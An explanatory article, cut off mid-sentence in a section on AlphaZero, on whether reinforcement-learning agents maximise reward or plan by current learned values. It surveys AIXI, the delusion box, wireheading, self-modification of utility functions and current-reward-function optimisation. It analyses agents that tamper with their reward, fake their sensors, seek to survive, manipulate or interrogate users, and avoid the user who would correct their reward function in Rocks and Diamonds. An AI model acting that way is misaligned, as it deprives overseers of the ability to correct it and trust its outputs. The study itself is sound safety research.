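# Do AI agents maximise expected future reward, or judge plans by what they currently value?

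## Reward, value and planning in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make decisions by trial and error. The agent takes an action, and its surroundings (the environment) change in response. From time to time the agent also receives a number, called the reward, that scores how things are going. Researchers have used the method to master Go and Atari games and to keep stratospheric balloons on course, and AI companies now use it to train language models.

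Textbooks describe the agent's objective as maximising expected future reward. This is uncontroversial as a description of the training procedure, but people dispute whether it also describes the trained agent. A capable agent might be a reward maximiser, which compares plans and picks the one it believes will bring the most reward. Or it might be a current-value planner, which picks the plan its present learned evaluators score highest, whatever reward would follow. A learned evaluator is whatever inside a trained agent scores the options it considers. Past rewards shaped it, but it may not refer to reward at all. Much of the time the two kinds of agent would behave alike. They would behave differently where an agent could get reward without doing the task, for instance by interfering with the mechanism that assigns reward, so people who work on AI safety care which kind training produces.

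### The training loop

An agent's policy is the mapping from situations to actions that training produces. In a small problem it can be a table with a row for each situation. In most current systems it is a neural network that takes in an observation and outputs a probability for each available action. After an action, or at the end of an episode, the training process gives the agent a number, the reward signal. The reward function is the rule or mechanism that produces this number, such as a video game's scoring code or a person with a keypad. In *Reinforcement learning*, an introduction for philosophers of mind, Haas describes reward in machine learning as the researcher's way of communicating what the agent should achieve.

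Single rewards matter less than their sum. The return from time t onwards is

G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

where the discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works out the effect for a reward of 1 at γ = 0.99. Fifteen steps away it counts as 0.86 and seventeen steps away as 0.84, so the quicker route wins. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts.

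Rewards are often delayed and infrequent, so most systems also learn to predict them. A reward model predicts the reward for a single step or output. A value function, also called the critic, estimates the expected return from a state, an action or a plan. In Haas's example, drinking coffee is rewarding and grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but grinding has a high expected value because it leads to the coffee. A good reward model would therefore score grinding near 0, while a good value function would score it highly. The high score depends on the agent's policy, meaning how it usually acts, so grinding would have no value if the agent never boiled the water.

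The standard method for learning a value function is temporal-difference learning. Haas explains it with a weather forecaster who on Monday gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday. The forecaster could wait until Saturday to find out how good the forecast was. Temporal-difference learning doesn't wait: if Tuesday's forecast for Saturday is 60%, Monday's figure comes down straight away. In symbols, after a step from state s to state s′ with reward r,

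V(s) ← V(s) + η·[r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)]

The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, which is the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the new state, minus the old estimate. The learning rate η (eta) sets the fraction of this error that is added to the old estimate. Suppose V(s) is 0.5, the reward is 1, the next state's value is 0.8 and γ is 0.9. The error is 1 + 0.72 − 0.5 = 1.22, and a learning rate of 0.1 raises V(s) to 0.622. If the old estimate had been right, the error would have been zero and V(s) would not have changed. In this basic form, the update applies only to states the agent has passed through.

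Credit assignment is the part of training that determines which computations a reward strengthens or weakens. Marvin Minsky described the problem in 1961, pointing out that each success involves a vast number of internal decisions. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) distinguishes temporal credit assignment, which identifies the past actions that deserve credit, from structural credit assignment, which identifies the neural network parameters that do. Both are hard because feedback is noisy and delayed and carries little information about causes. This makes luck difficult to tell from skill, so training can strengthen a computation that merely happened to be running when the agent succeeded.

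### Acting with and without a world model

A model-free agent learns a policy, a value function or both, and does not explicitly predict what its actions will lead to. In policy-gradient methods, the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to increase the expected return, which makes actions that preceded high returns more probable. Actor-critic methods make these adjustments less noisy by training a value function (the critic) alongside the policy (the actor). The critic supplies a baseline for judging how well an action turned out, and the actor can run without it once training is over. Q-learning, another model-free method, learns a value for every action in every state, and the agent takes the action with the highest value.

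A model-based agent has a world model as well, a learned model of what follows from its actions. With it the agent can plan, which here means rolling out several courses of action in imagination and comparing them. A common way to score an imagined plan of k steps is

predicted rewards for the k steps, each discounted + γᵏ·V(the state where the plan stops)

The reward model predicts rewards over the steps the agent has imagined, and the value function estimates the rewards after that. DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero search ahead and use a learned value function in roughly this way. According to Murphy, world models are attractive because they reduce the need for real interactions, whereas model-free methods may need a very large number before they find a good policy.

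In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that foresighted planning may or may not develop inside a model-free network, whereas programmers build it into a model-based agent. But the model-based agent's planner cannot query the true reward function about hypothetical outcomes. It learns about that function only from the rewards that arrive, so every number it uses to compare plans comes from something it has learned.

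### Three claims in one sentence

Murphy writes that the agent's goal is to choose a policy that maximises the sum of expected rewards, and Pignatelli and colleagues use nearly the same words. This is a fair summary of the mathematical problem, but as a description of an actual trained agent, it combines claims that need separate evidence.

One claim is that the training algorithm adjusts the policy towards more reward. This is more or less true by construction for policy-gradient methods, although they are only guaranteed to reach a local optimum. Q-learning can fail to converge when it uses a neural network instead of a table of values. The claim implies nothing about how the policy works internally, since it could be true of a policy that is just a lookup table and can't predict anything.

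Another claim is that the trained agent behaves in a way that earns a lot of reward. Anyone can check this by counting the reward, and the result depends on where they count it.

The dispute is about whether an agent chooses a plan because it predicts that the plan will bring reward. To choose this way, the agent must represent reward in some form, predict how much different plans will bring, and use those predictions to decide which plan to carry out. An agent can earn high reward without doing any of this, and a reward maximiser can earn very little if its predictions are bad.

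*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows that training a policy towards reward does not guarantee that it will earn much reward in new situations. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. In the training levels the coin always lay at the far right, against a wall, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They earned much less reward than in the old levels, although training had pushed the policy towards reward throughout. The result rules out a policy that was tracking the coin, but it does not settle whether the agents were planning for reward. An agent that planned for reward and wrongly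 expected to find it at the wall would also have run there.

It is easy to infer an agent's aims from those of the algorithm that trains it. Byrnes complains that even experts sometimes talk as if these agents made plans to maximise future reward, and Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues at length against the inference. The "reward hypothesis" of Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, can add to the confusion. It holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as the maximisation of expected cumulative reward. This is a thesis about what a reward signal can express, and Murphy remarks that its truth depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". Even if it is true, it does not settle which goal a particular agent ends up with after training on a particular signal.

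### How an estimate of return can miss the reward

An obvious objection to the distinction is that an agent that judges plans by what it currently values also seems to maximise expected reward. Training fits its value function to the return, which is made up of rewards, so when it picks the plan with the highest value, it seems to be picking the plan with the highest predicted reward.

The objection would have a lot of force if learning were perfect. Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, note that the true model of an environment and the true value function agree by definition. Learned versions need not agree, and if an agent learns the two independently, they may do so only in the limit, as each converges on the truth. Until then, the agent can have two different estimates of how much reward a course of action will bring.

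Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much an agent's world model and value function disagree. They run the model forward k steps from a given state, add up the predicted rewards, and add the value function's estimate for the state it reaches, much as a planner does when it scores a plan. The result comes from the value function alone when k = 0 and from the model alone as k approaches infinity, so the spread of results across different values of k measures the disagreement. In a five-by-five grid, the researchers left every move into the top-left square out of the training data, and the spread was low in the squares the agent had visited and higher in the one it hadn't. In five video games, after 100 million steps of training, the spread was low on training levels and higher on new ones, and it shrank as the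 number of training levels increased.

Even a perfectly learned value function can leave out available reward, because it estimates the return under a particular policy. If the policy always walks past a certain door, the correct value of standing in front of the door excludes any reward behind it. A planner, however, can consider opening the door. *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) treats a version of this mismatch as an engineering fault. In the systems it discusses, the value function learns from the behaviour of a policy that does no searching, while a planner chooses the agent's actions. Once the planner's choices differ enough from that policy's, the value function no longer reliably predicts the planner's results.

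In the game CoinRun, a trained critic's value estimates tracked something other than reward. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin in view. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be, but the actor kept going and passed through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far. The reward came from the coin, the critic responded to the wall, and the policy just moved right, but nobody could have told these apart in the training levels.

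This is good evidence that a value function can fit the return closely in training and still assign value to something other than the source of reward. It is weaker evidence about planners, because the critic in this system helped train the actor but did not choose its moves. The failure appeared only in levels unlike those used in training, and placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agents go for it far more often.

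### A robot, some cans and a button

A small example helps compare the two kinds of agent. A robot tidies a room and earns a reward of 1 for each can it drops in the bin. A button on the wall is wired to the reward mechanism, and pressing it would deliver a reward of 10. The robot has never pressed the button, but its world model includes the button and the wire, perhaps because the robot has read the manual. The discount factor is 0.9, and the robot has time either to bin three cans, one per step, or to press the button once, straight away.

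The cans bring a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, and the button brings 10. The robot also has a learned evaluator, the product of many days among the cans, which gives 1 to each can in the bin and 0 to a press of the button. With the same discounting it scores the plans like this:

| Plan | Return the world model predicts | Score from the learned evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Bin three cans | 2.71 | 2.71 |
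| Press the button | 10 | 0 |

A reward maximiser ranks the plans by the middle column and presses the button. It doesn't need to be certain that the button works, because any probability above 27.1% gives pressing it the higher expected return. The button doesn't have to be close either. After a walk of twelve steps with no cans on the way, the 10 would still count as 2.82.

A current-value planner ranks the plans by the right-hand column and bins the cans. It can have the same world model and history of rewards, and it may even predict correctly that a press would deliver 10, but it doesn't rank plans by that prediction.

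The button also illustrates two terms common in the literature. Reward tampering means changing the mechanism that produces the reward, or its inputs, instead of doing the task. Wireheading means seeking the reward signal itself instead of what it was meant to track, as a robot does if it presses the button to get the reward of 10.

The evaluator's 0 is a mistake relative to the training target, since a value function that predicted return perfectly would give the press a 10. But the can-binning robot differs from a reward maximiser with a false belief about buttons in what it takes to change its choice. Suppose neither robot knows about the wire and someone tells them. The reward maximiser heads for the button at once because its forecast of reward has changed. The current-value planner updates its world model but keeps the same ranking until training alters the evaluator.

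Byrnes makes the same point in *Reward button alignment* (2025). He argues that telling an agent about a reward button is not enough; the agent has to press it and get the reward a few times, just as people become addicted to a drug by taking it, not by hearing about it. The example supports this. If each press closes a tenth of the gap between the evaluator's score and 10, the score for the button goes from 0 to 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, which is level with the cans. The fourth press takes it to 3.44. From then on the current-value planner presses the button as well, and an observer can no longer tell from its behaviour which kind of agent it is. Byrnes argues from the drug analogy and from how temporal-difference updates work, and he reports no experiment with an agent of this kind.

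The example makes two assumptions that might not hold in a real system. The first is that an untried button scores 0. A neural network also assigns scores to inputs it wasn't trained on, so a button that looked like something rewarding could start with a high score. Byrnes himself says that this sort of generalisation is always hard to predict. The second is that the world model is rich enough to represent the wiring. In a planner like MuZero, the reward model learns only from rewards the agent has received, so it would also give the untouched button 0, and the two columns of the table would agree.

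Designs also differ in how quickly knowledge passes from the world model to the evaluator. In Dyna, an older method that Farquhar and colleagues use for comparison, the value function learns from imagined experience as well as real experience. If the robot's model predicted the 10, the value function could learn from imagined presses, and a planner built this way might come to favour the button without ever having pressed it. Curiosity could also lead the robot to the button. Filos and colleagues showed that an agent can explore more effectively by heading for states where its model and its value function disagree, and for this robot the button is such a state.

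## Up to 2021: Theoretical agents that maximise reward, and agents that judge the future by their present goals

The earliest agents in this dispute are mathematical definitions and were never trained. Each one chooses its actions by a formula that includes its objective, whereas the researchers who studied CoinRun had to infer their agents' objectives from behaviour. Anyone can therefore use the formula to work out what a theoretical agent would do if it could interfere with its own reward.

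### AIXI, a reward maximiser by construction

In the early 2000s the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed AIXI, a model of an ideal agent that could learn to act well in any computable environment. AIXI lives for m cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ, and the environment responds with an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a reward rₖ. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole decision rule on one line:

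aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖ, rₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘ, rₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The round brackets after each max and Σ show what it ranges over. The rule is easiest to read from the right, where each q is a computer program that might be generating the environment's responses. The last sum covers every program that, given AIXI's actions, reproduces the observations and rewards so far and the future ones under consideration. A program of ℓ(q) bits has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves the weight. If only two programs fit the past, one of 10 bits and one of 12, the shorter gets 80% of the total weight.

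The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end of AIXI's life. At each turn, the formula alternates between picking the best action (the maxima) and averaging over the environment's possible responses (the sums), much as a chess program alternates between its own moves and its opponent's.

AIXI learns by discarding programs whose predictions turn out to be wrong. This changes what it predicts, including how the environment gives reward, but it never changes the quantity in the square brackets. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise describes AIXI as starting out highly uncertain about both the environment and the reward function, and as maximising expected cumulative reward averaged over all computable environments. No computer can run AIXI, but Hutter describes an approximation that learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without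 being given the rules.

AIXI has no learned evaluator whose output could differ from its forecast of reward, so in the example of the robot and the cans it would behave like the reward maximiser.

Hutter was less sure that AIXI would exploit its own reward mechanism. He thought a robot with an AIXI brain probably wouldn't "take drugs", meaning hack its reward system, because death would cut its long-term reward short. But this argument gives AIXI no reason to avoid a safe hack.

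Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency* that AIXI suits an agent separate from its environment, whereas a real agent is made of the same pieces as the world around it. A real agent might therefore find ways to alter its sensors, its reward mechanism or its own program. AIXI leaves out these possibilities, so theorists had to add them to the model before they could study them.

### The delusion box

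Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, added control over the sensors. Their delusion box sits between the environment and the agent. One part of each action affects the environment in the ordinary way, and the other is a small program that the box applies to the next observation before the agent receives it. The box initially passes observations through unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked which of four agents, all modelled on AIXI but with different objectives, would use the box to deceive themselves.

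The reinforcement-learning agent maximises reward, which lies between 0 and 1 and arrives as part of the observation. It can program the box to replace every reward with 1. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence and r̄ the average reward it expects from honest work. Relying on the box is worth at least P per step. Honest work is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that it would earn full reward in a world without a box. So the agent will use the box once

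P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

For r̄ = 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to make P as high as the argument requires.

The goal-seeking agent receives no reward signal. It gets a utility of 1, once only, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that value. It also uses the box, to feed itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success. If two fake observations would do and the real task takes five steps, the agent will choose the box when the chance of it working is above 2^(2−5), or one in eight. The prediction-seeking agent scores a point each time it correctly predicts its next observation, so it programs the box to produce a predictable sequence.

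Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to leave the box alone. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, and it learns nothing about the outside world from a box that shows it what it has programmed itself. Ring and Orseau argue that it will not consistently use the box.

The goal-seeking agent shows that removing the reward signal does not remove the problem, because its utility depends on what it observes, and it can fake what it observes. Doing so also stops it from seeing the real world, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent needs to overwrite only its reward and can still see everything else.

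Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code as well. A reinforcement-learning agent with a working delusion box can collect full reward for as long as its code survives, so only losing that code can reduce its reward. In a simplified case, where the only alternative to its own code is a program that always earns 0, the agent's best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. They present these claims as statements with supporting arguments and give full proofs only where they can.

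Theorists at the time applied such conclusions to real systems. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a paper on the goals of future AI, describes the reinforcement learners of its day as agents "whose only goal is to maximize expected reward" and warns that they may wirehead. It contrasts them with future agents whose utility function would assign value to states of affairs. The quoted description is true of AIXI by definition, but for trained agents it was an assumption that the delusion box results do not test.

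### Giving the agent its own utility function

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed a change to the decision rule itself. An observation-utility maximiser predicts whole histories of actions and observations, as AIXI does. But where AIXI adds up the rewards in each history, this agent applies a utility function that it already has:

AIXI's score for a history = rₖ + … + rₘ

observation-utility score = U(a₁, o₁, …, aₘ, oₘ)

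A reward mechanism in the outside world then has no special status. If the agent considers hacking it, the agent predicts the outcome and scores it with U, which may assign no value to a high reward reading. Dewey also allowed for uncertainty about the right utility function by having the agent consider several candidates and weight each one by its probability given what the agent has seen.

Researchers are still working out the mathematics of this substitution. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a wider class of utility functions over histories. This requires deciding how to score a hypothesis that predicts only the beginning of a history, which some people interpret as a chance that the agent dies.

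A fixed utility function does not by itself protect an agent from the delusion box, since Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent had such a function and was still vulnerable. A utility function that also takes the agent's actions into account could give a low score to any history in which the agent used the box, but its designer would have to recognise every action that amounts to self-deception.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, tried to avoid this problem by having the agent infer a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then apply its utility function to the state of the modelled environment. Hibbard gives the example of an owner whose two dogs are out of sight in the kitchen. The owner cares whether the dogs are happy and judges this from a mental model, so covering the owner's eyes would not make the dogs any happier and would make it harder to look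 after them.

One of Hibbard's two worked examples shows how this can make self-deception lower an agent's score. The environment contains a true-or-false variable that takes a new random value every four steps. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matched the variable and 0 otherwise. It normally sees the variable, but it can overwrite what it sees. If it keeps watching, it can predict the variable on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. If it overwrites its observations, it has to guess every time and averages only 0.5, so it leaves its sensors alone.

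This depends on the environment staying unpredictable. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need observations and so would stop placing extra value on them. The designer also has to describe the thing to value before the agent has learned its model. For example, a utility function that equals 1 when a certain John Smith is healthy works only if the agent's model contains something that matches the description of Smith and of health. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard points out that a bad model creates simpler dangers than wireheading, as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots themselves while trying to dry their hair.

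Hibbard offers two examples and says they do not prove that a whole class of agents avoids self-deception. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give a counterexample and conclude that utility functions over states do not guarantee that an agent avoids wireheading, since some of them directly assign high utility to self-delusion. Basing utility on a world model rather than on observations therefore removes one reason for self-deception, but whether an agent deceives itself still depends on the content of its utility function.

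### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

An agent with a good utility function might still replace it with one that is easier to satisfy. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied this in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, using a model in which every action has two parts. One part acts on the world, and the other selects the utility function the agent will have at the next step. They deliberately exaggerated the agent's powers by letting it make any modification at any time.

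In their example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command in place of a move, it can change its utility function to one that returns 1 in every situation. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future. Write uₜ for the utility function it has now, at step t, and uₖ₊₁ for the one it will have just after some later step k. A hedonistic agent adds up

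γᵏ⁻ᵗ · uₖ₊₁(history up to step k)

over all future steps, so each moment gets the score that the agent's utility function will assign by then. Realistic and ignorant agents add up

γᵏ⁻ᵗ · uₜ(history up to step k)

and thus score the whole future with the utility function they have today. The realistic agent also takes into account that a modified successor would choose different actions. The ignorant agent plans as if its present policy would stay in charge whatever it modified.

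| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it expects to act later | Attitude to self-modification | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Either | Seeks it | Lives on only to enjoy its deluded utility |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Indifferent | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | The present one | The future one | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |

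The hedonistic chess player types the command because a utility of 1 at every step, with γ = 0.9, adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the most that any future could be worth. The realistic chess player foresees that its successor would be content with any move and would stop trying to win. That future is bad by its present utility function, so it doesn't type the command. The ignorant agent gives equal value to two plans that differ only in a self-modification, so it might pick the ruinous one.

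In 2016, Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by the original utility function in every situation that actually arises. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Hibbard had already shown that an optimal agent need not modify itself, assuming it changes only for a strict improvement. The 2016 theorem covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties arbitrarily.

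The theorem rules out only changes to the utility function. The chess player's original utility is the reward it receives, so a realistic version would leave its utility function alone but might still reprogram the chess software to report a win after every move. Because its present goal is reward, judging the future by that goal makes it a reward maximiser. An agent that judges plans by its current values differs from a reward maximiser only if those values score something other than the reward it will receive.

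Keeping the present goal also has drawbacks. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to fix it. An agent whose utility function is supposed to improve as it learns may modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove its habit of exploring, since trying unpromising actions lowers its expected utility.

### Current-reward-function optimisation

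Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, brought these ideas together in the ordinary vocabulary of reinforcement learning. They credit the central one to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines, theoretical agents that can rewrite any part of their own code. Let Sₜ be the state of the world at step t, Θₜ the reward function in force at that step, and R(Sₜ; Θₜ) the reward that this function gives to that state. At step k, a standard agent picks the plan with the highest expected value of

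R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ)

An agent that practises current-reward-function optimisation picks the plan with the highest expected value of

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ)

The two agents differ only in the subscripts of Θ. The standard agent scores each future state by the reward function that will hold at that time, so it gains if it can install one that gives higher rewards. The other agent scores all future states by the function that holds now. It cannot change that function retroactively, so installing a different one later would not raise those scores.

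In the pseudo-code, the standard agent's world model predicts rewards, and the agent adds them up. The current-reward-function agent's world model predicts states, and the agent applies its present reward function to each one. It therefore needs a reward function that it can apply to states it has only predicted.

If someone changes this agent's reward function tomorrow, its choices from then on will serve the new function and may undo today's work. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency (TI) and describe two ways to deal with it. A TI-considering agent predicts what its later self will do under the later reward function. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will always choose by its present function, even when that function will change.

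Suppose the robot from the previous section has three steps, earns 1 for each can it bins, and can flip a switch as it sets out without losing any time. The switch installs a reward function that pays 10 at every step, whatever happens. Suppose also that a robot with the new function stands still, because it has nothing to gain by moving. Without discounting, the agents score the two plans like this:

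| Agent | Leave the switch and bin three cans | Flip the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 | 30 |
| TI-considering | 3 | 0 |
| TI-ignoring | 3 | 3 |

The standard agent flips the switch. The TI-considering agent foresees that flipping it would lead to three steps of standing still, which its present reward function scores at 0, so it leaves the switch alone and would stop anyone else from flipping it. The TI-ignoring agent expects to bin three cans either way, so it has no preference, but if it flips the switch by accident it will bin none.

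### Reading the causal diagrams

Everitt and colleagues derive their results from causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it is trying to maximise, and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show what can affect what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. The agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. A path does not guarantee such a reason, so the diagrams can rule out a motive for tampering but cannot prove that there is one.

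For the standard agent, the diagram contains two kinds of path from the first action, A₁, to the next reward, R₂:

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

Along the path through S₂, the agent earns reward legitimately, by changing the state of the world. The path through Θ₂ runs through the reward function, so the agent can also earn reward by tampering with it.

Current-reward-function optimisation removes the direct arrow from Θ₂ to the rewards that the first decision is trying to maximise, because the function Θ₁ now scores all of them. In the TI-considering agent's diagram a longer path remains:

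A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

The next reward function (Θ₂) still affects the next action (A₂), which affects the world and, through it, a reward that the agent cares about today. So the agent has a reason to influence Θ₂, and the best way to keep A₂ in line with its present aims is to keep Θ₂ as it is. In the TI-ignoring agent's diagram, later actions do not depend on later reward functions, and no path leads from Θ₂ to any reward, so this agent has no reason to protect or change its reward function.

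### Rocks and Diamonds

The running example of the 2021 paper is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them. At each step it earns

Θ(diamond) · (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ(rock) · (rocks in the goal area)

The designers want diamonds in the goal area and no rocks, so Θ(diamond) should be +1 and Θ(rock) should be −1. But the agent starts with a faulty reward function that rewards rocks instead. Each setting has its own tile on the grid, and standing on that tile flips the setting between +1 and −1. A user stands on another tile and corrects both settings when the agent comes by. The designers expect the agent to walk past the user and stay off the tiles that flip the settings.

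A standard agent sets both values to +1 and then collects everything. With the grid's one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it would receive a reward of 3 per step, instead of the −1 that a correct reward function would give.

The TI-considering agent stays off the settings and also goes around the user, because a corrected successor would stop gathering rocks. It then gathers rocks without having changed its reward function, but it has kept anyone from repairing that function. Everitt and colleagues count this as tampering too, since the designers relied on the user's correction.

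The TI-ignoring agent also starts out preferring rocks, but it has no reason to avoid the user or visit the settings. It crosses the user's tile, receives the correction and gathers diamonds from then on, as the designers intended.

The agent behaves well here because the user's correction is a good one. It would be equally indifferent to a change caused by a malfunction or a vandal. The 2016 paper treats much the same indifference as a hazard, since an ignorant agent might wreck itself, while the 2021 paper treats it as a way to keep an agent correctable. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

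The learning algorithm may also determine whether an agent is TI-ignoring or TI-considering. Q-learning updates its values as if the agent will next take the action it rates highest, and Everitt and colleagues suggest that it may be TI-ignoring by nature. SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes next, and some variants may be TI-considering.

Their guarantees depend on assumptions about the reward function. It must be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect it, an agent might change it to convince them that it is willing to cooperate. The reward for a state must also depend only on that state, not on which reward function the agent has at the time. The result for TI-considering agents also requires that reward functions carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might alter its reward function to learn something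 from the user's reaction. Everitt and colleagues accept that many real settings will not fully meet these conditions.

### Tampering with inputs and with people

Current-reward-function optimisation addresses tampering with the reward function, such as rewriting its code. Some versions of a Super Mario game contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent might use it to set its own score. But an agent can also leave the reward function intact and feed it false information. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a self-driving car finds a fault in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, so it stops driving.

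Scoring the future by the present reward function doesn't remove an agent's incentive to falsify its inputs. In another version of Rocks and Diamonds, the agent sees only four tiles at a time and can stick pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. A reward function that counts the diamonds in the image gives four fakes a score of 4. The present reward function already scores the fakes this way, so an agent that judges the future by it has as much reason to cheat as one that doesn't.

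Everitt and colleagues consider two remedies. One is a reward function that depends on the agent's entire history of actions and observations. If some fixed course of action reliably does the task, there is a function of this kind that rewards only following it. In the camera example, it would reward moving one step up, one step to the right and then stopping. But anyone who could write that function could program those moves directly.

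The other remedy develops Hibbard's proposal and computes reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that has stuck a picture on its lens still knows where the diamonds are, so a reward function that could read this knowledge would not reward the fakes. Reading it is difficult because the same belief can be encoded in different ways. One world model might encode 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 and not in state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). If training switched the model from one encoding to the other, an unchanged reward function would reward the opposite of what the designers wanted. A TI-ignoring agent at least has no reason to deliberately change the encoding.

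Designers often train a reward function on people's judgements, so an agent could also change the function by influencing those people. A TI-ignoring agent has no motive to influence people in order to change its future reward function, but it doesn't prepare for corrections either. Everitt and colleagues therefore also discuss agents that try to find out what the user intends. In one design, the agent treats the intended reward function as fixed but unknown, and the user's feedback as evidence about it. In Rocks and Diamonds, such an agent goes straight to the user to get that feedback. In another design, the agent works out what feedback the user would have given if the agent had followed a harmless fixed policy, and optimises the reward function that this feedback would have produced.

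Neither design gains from pushing the user towards an easier goal if its assumptions hold. Agents of either design may still seek more information than the user would like to give, and Everitt and colleagues raise the possibility of an agent that forcibly interrogates people about their preferences. The design that treats feedback as evidence also needs a correct account of how feedback relates to what the user wants. The designer has to supply that account because the agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn the relationship from data. If the account is wrong, the agent may accept manipulated feedback as genuine or ignore a valid correction.

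Abram Demski distinguishes an easy wireheading problem from a hard one. In the easy problem, the designers already have a procedure that scores outcomes correctly, and they need to connect it to the agent so that the agent won't tamper with it. Dewey's solution works for this problem. The agent uses the procedure to evaluate the futures it imagines and does not try to predict and maximise the procedure's later output. In the hard problem, no such procedure exists, so the agent must learn what people value from the people themselves, whom it can deceive or pressure. Current-reward-function optimisation solves the easy problem under the assumptions above. It helps much less with the hard one, because the present reward function may score a manipulated person as a satisfied one.

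### Objectives that nobody had to train

All these agents have their objectives by design. Everitt and colleagues claim that a standard reinforcement-learning agent, which they define as anything that optimises a cumulative reward signal, may have a reason to tamper with its reward function. The claim is sound for agents that fit this definition, but we cannot conclude from it that a neural network fits the definition just because it was trained with a reward signal. The CoinRun agents show that networks can end up pursuing something other than reward, or at least looking for reward in the wrong place.

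The same goes for the more reassuring results. The realistic agent of 2016 and the current-reward-function agents of 2021 judge the future by their present goals because their equations define them that way. The proofs give no reason to think that ordinary training would produce such an agent. Everitt and colleagues say that their paper covers only outer alignment, which concerns the objective that designers use in training, and not inner alignment, which concerns the objective that the trained system adopts. They also left it to later work to turn their design principles into practical algorithms, and an algorithm built on the idea followed in 2026.

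Current-reward-function agents can also run their reward function on any state they imagine, whereas a trained planner usually has only learned estimates.

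## 2021: Planning agents whose plans are scored by a learned value function

DeepMind's AlphaZero and MuZero are the best-known planners that use learned estimates. Both choose moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which runs through many short imagined sequences of moves, called simulations, and keeps a running score for each move tried. Very few of the numbers used to choose a move are real rewards.

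### How AlphaZero chooses a move

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained AlphaZero on chess, shogi and Go, giving it only the rules. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and a value, v, which estimates the game's result from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). In training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations before every move.

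Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves that are already in the search tree. At every position it takes the move with the highest total of

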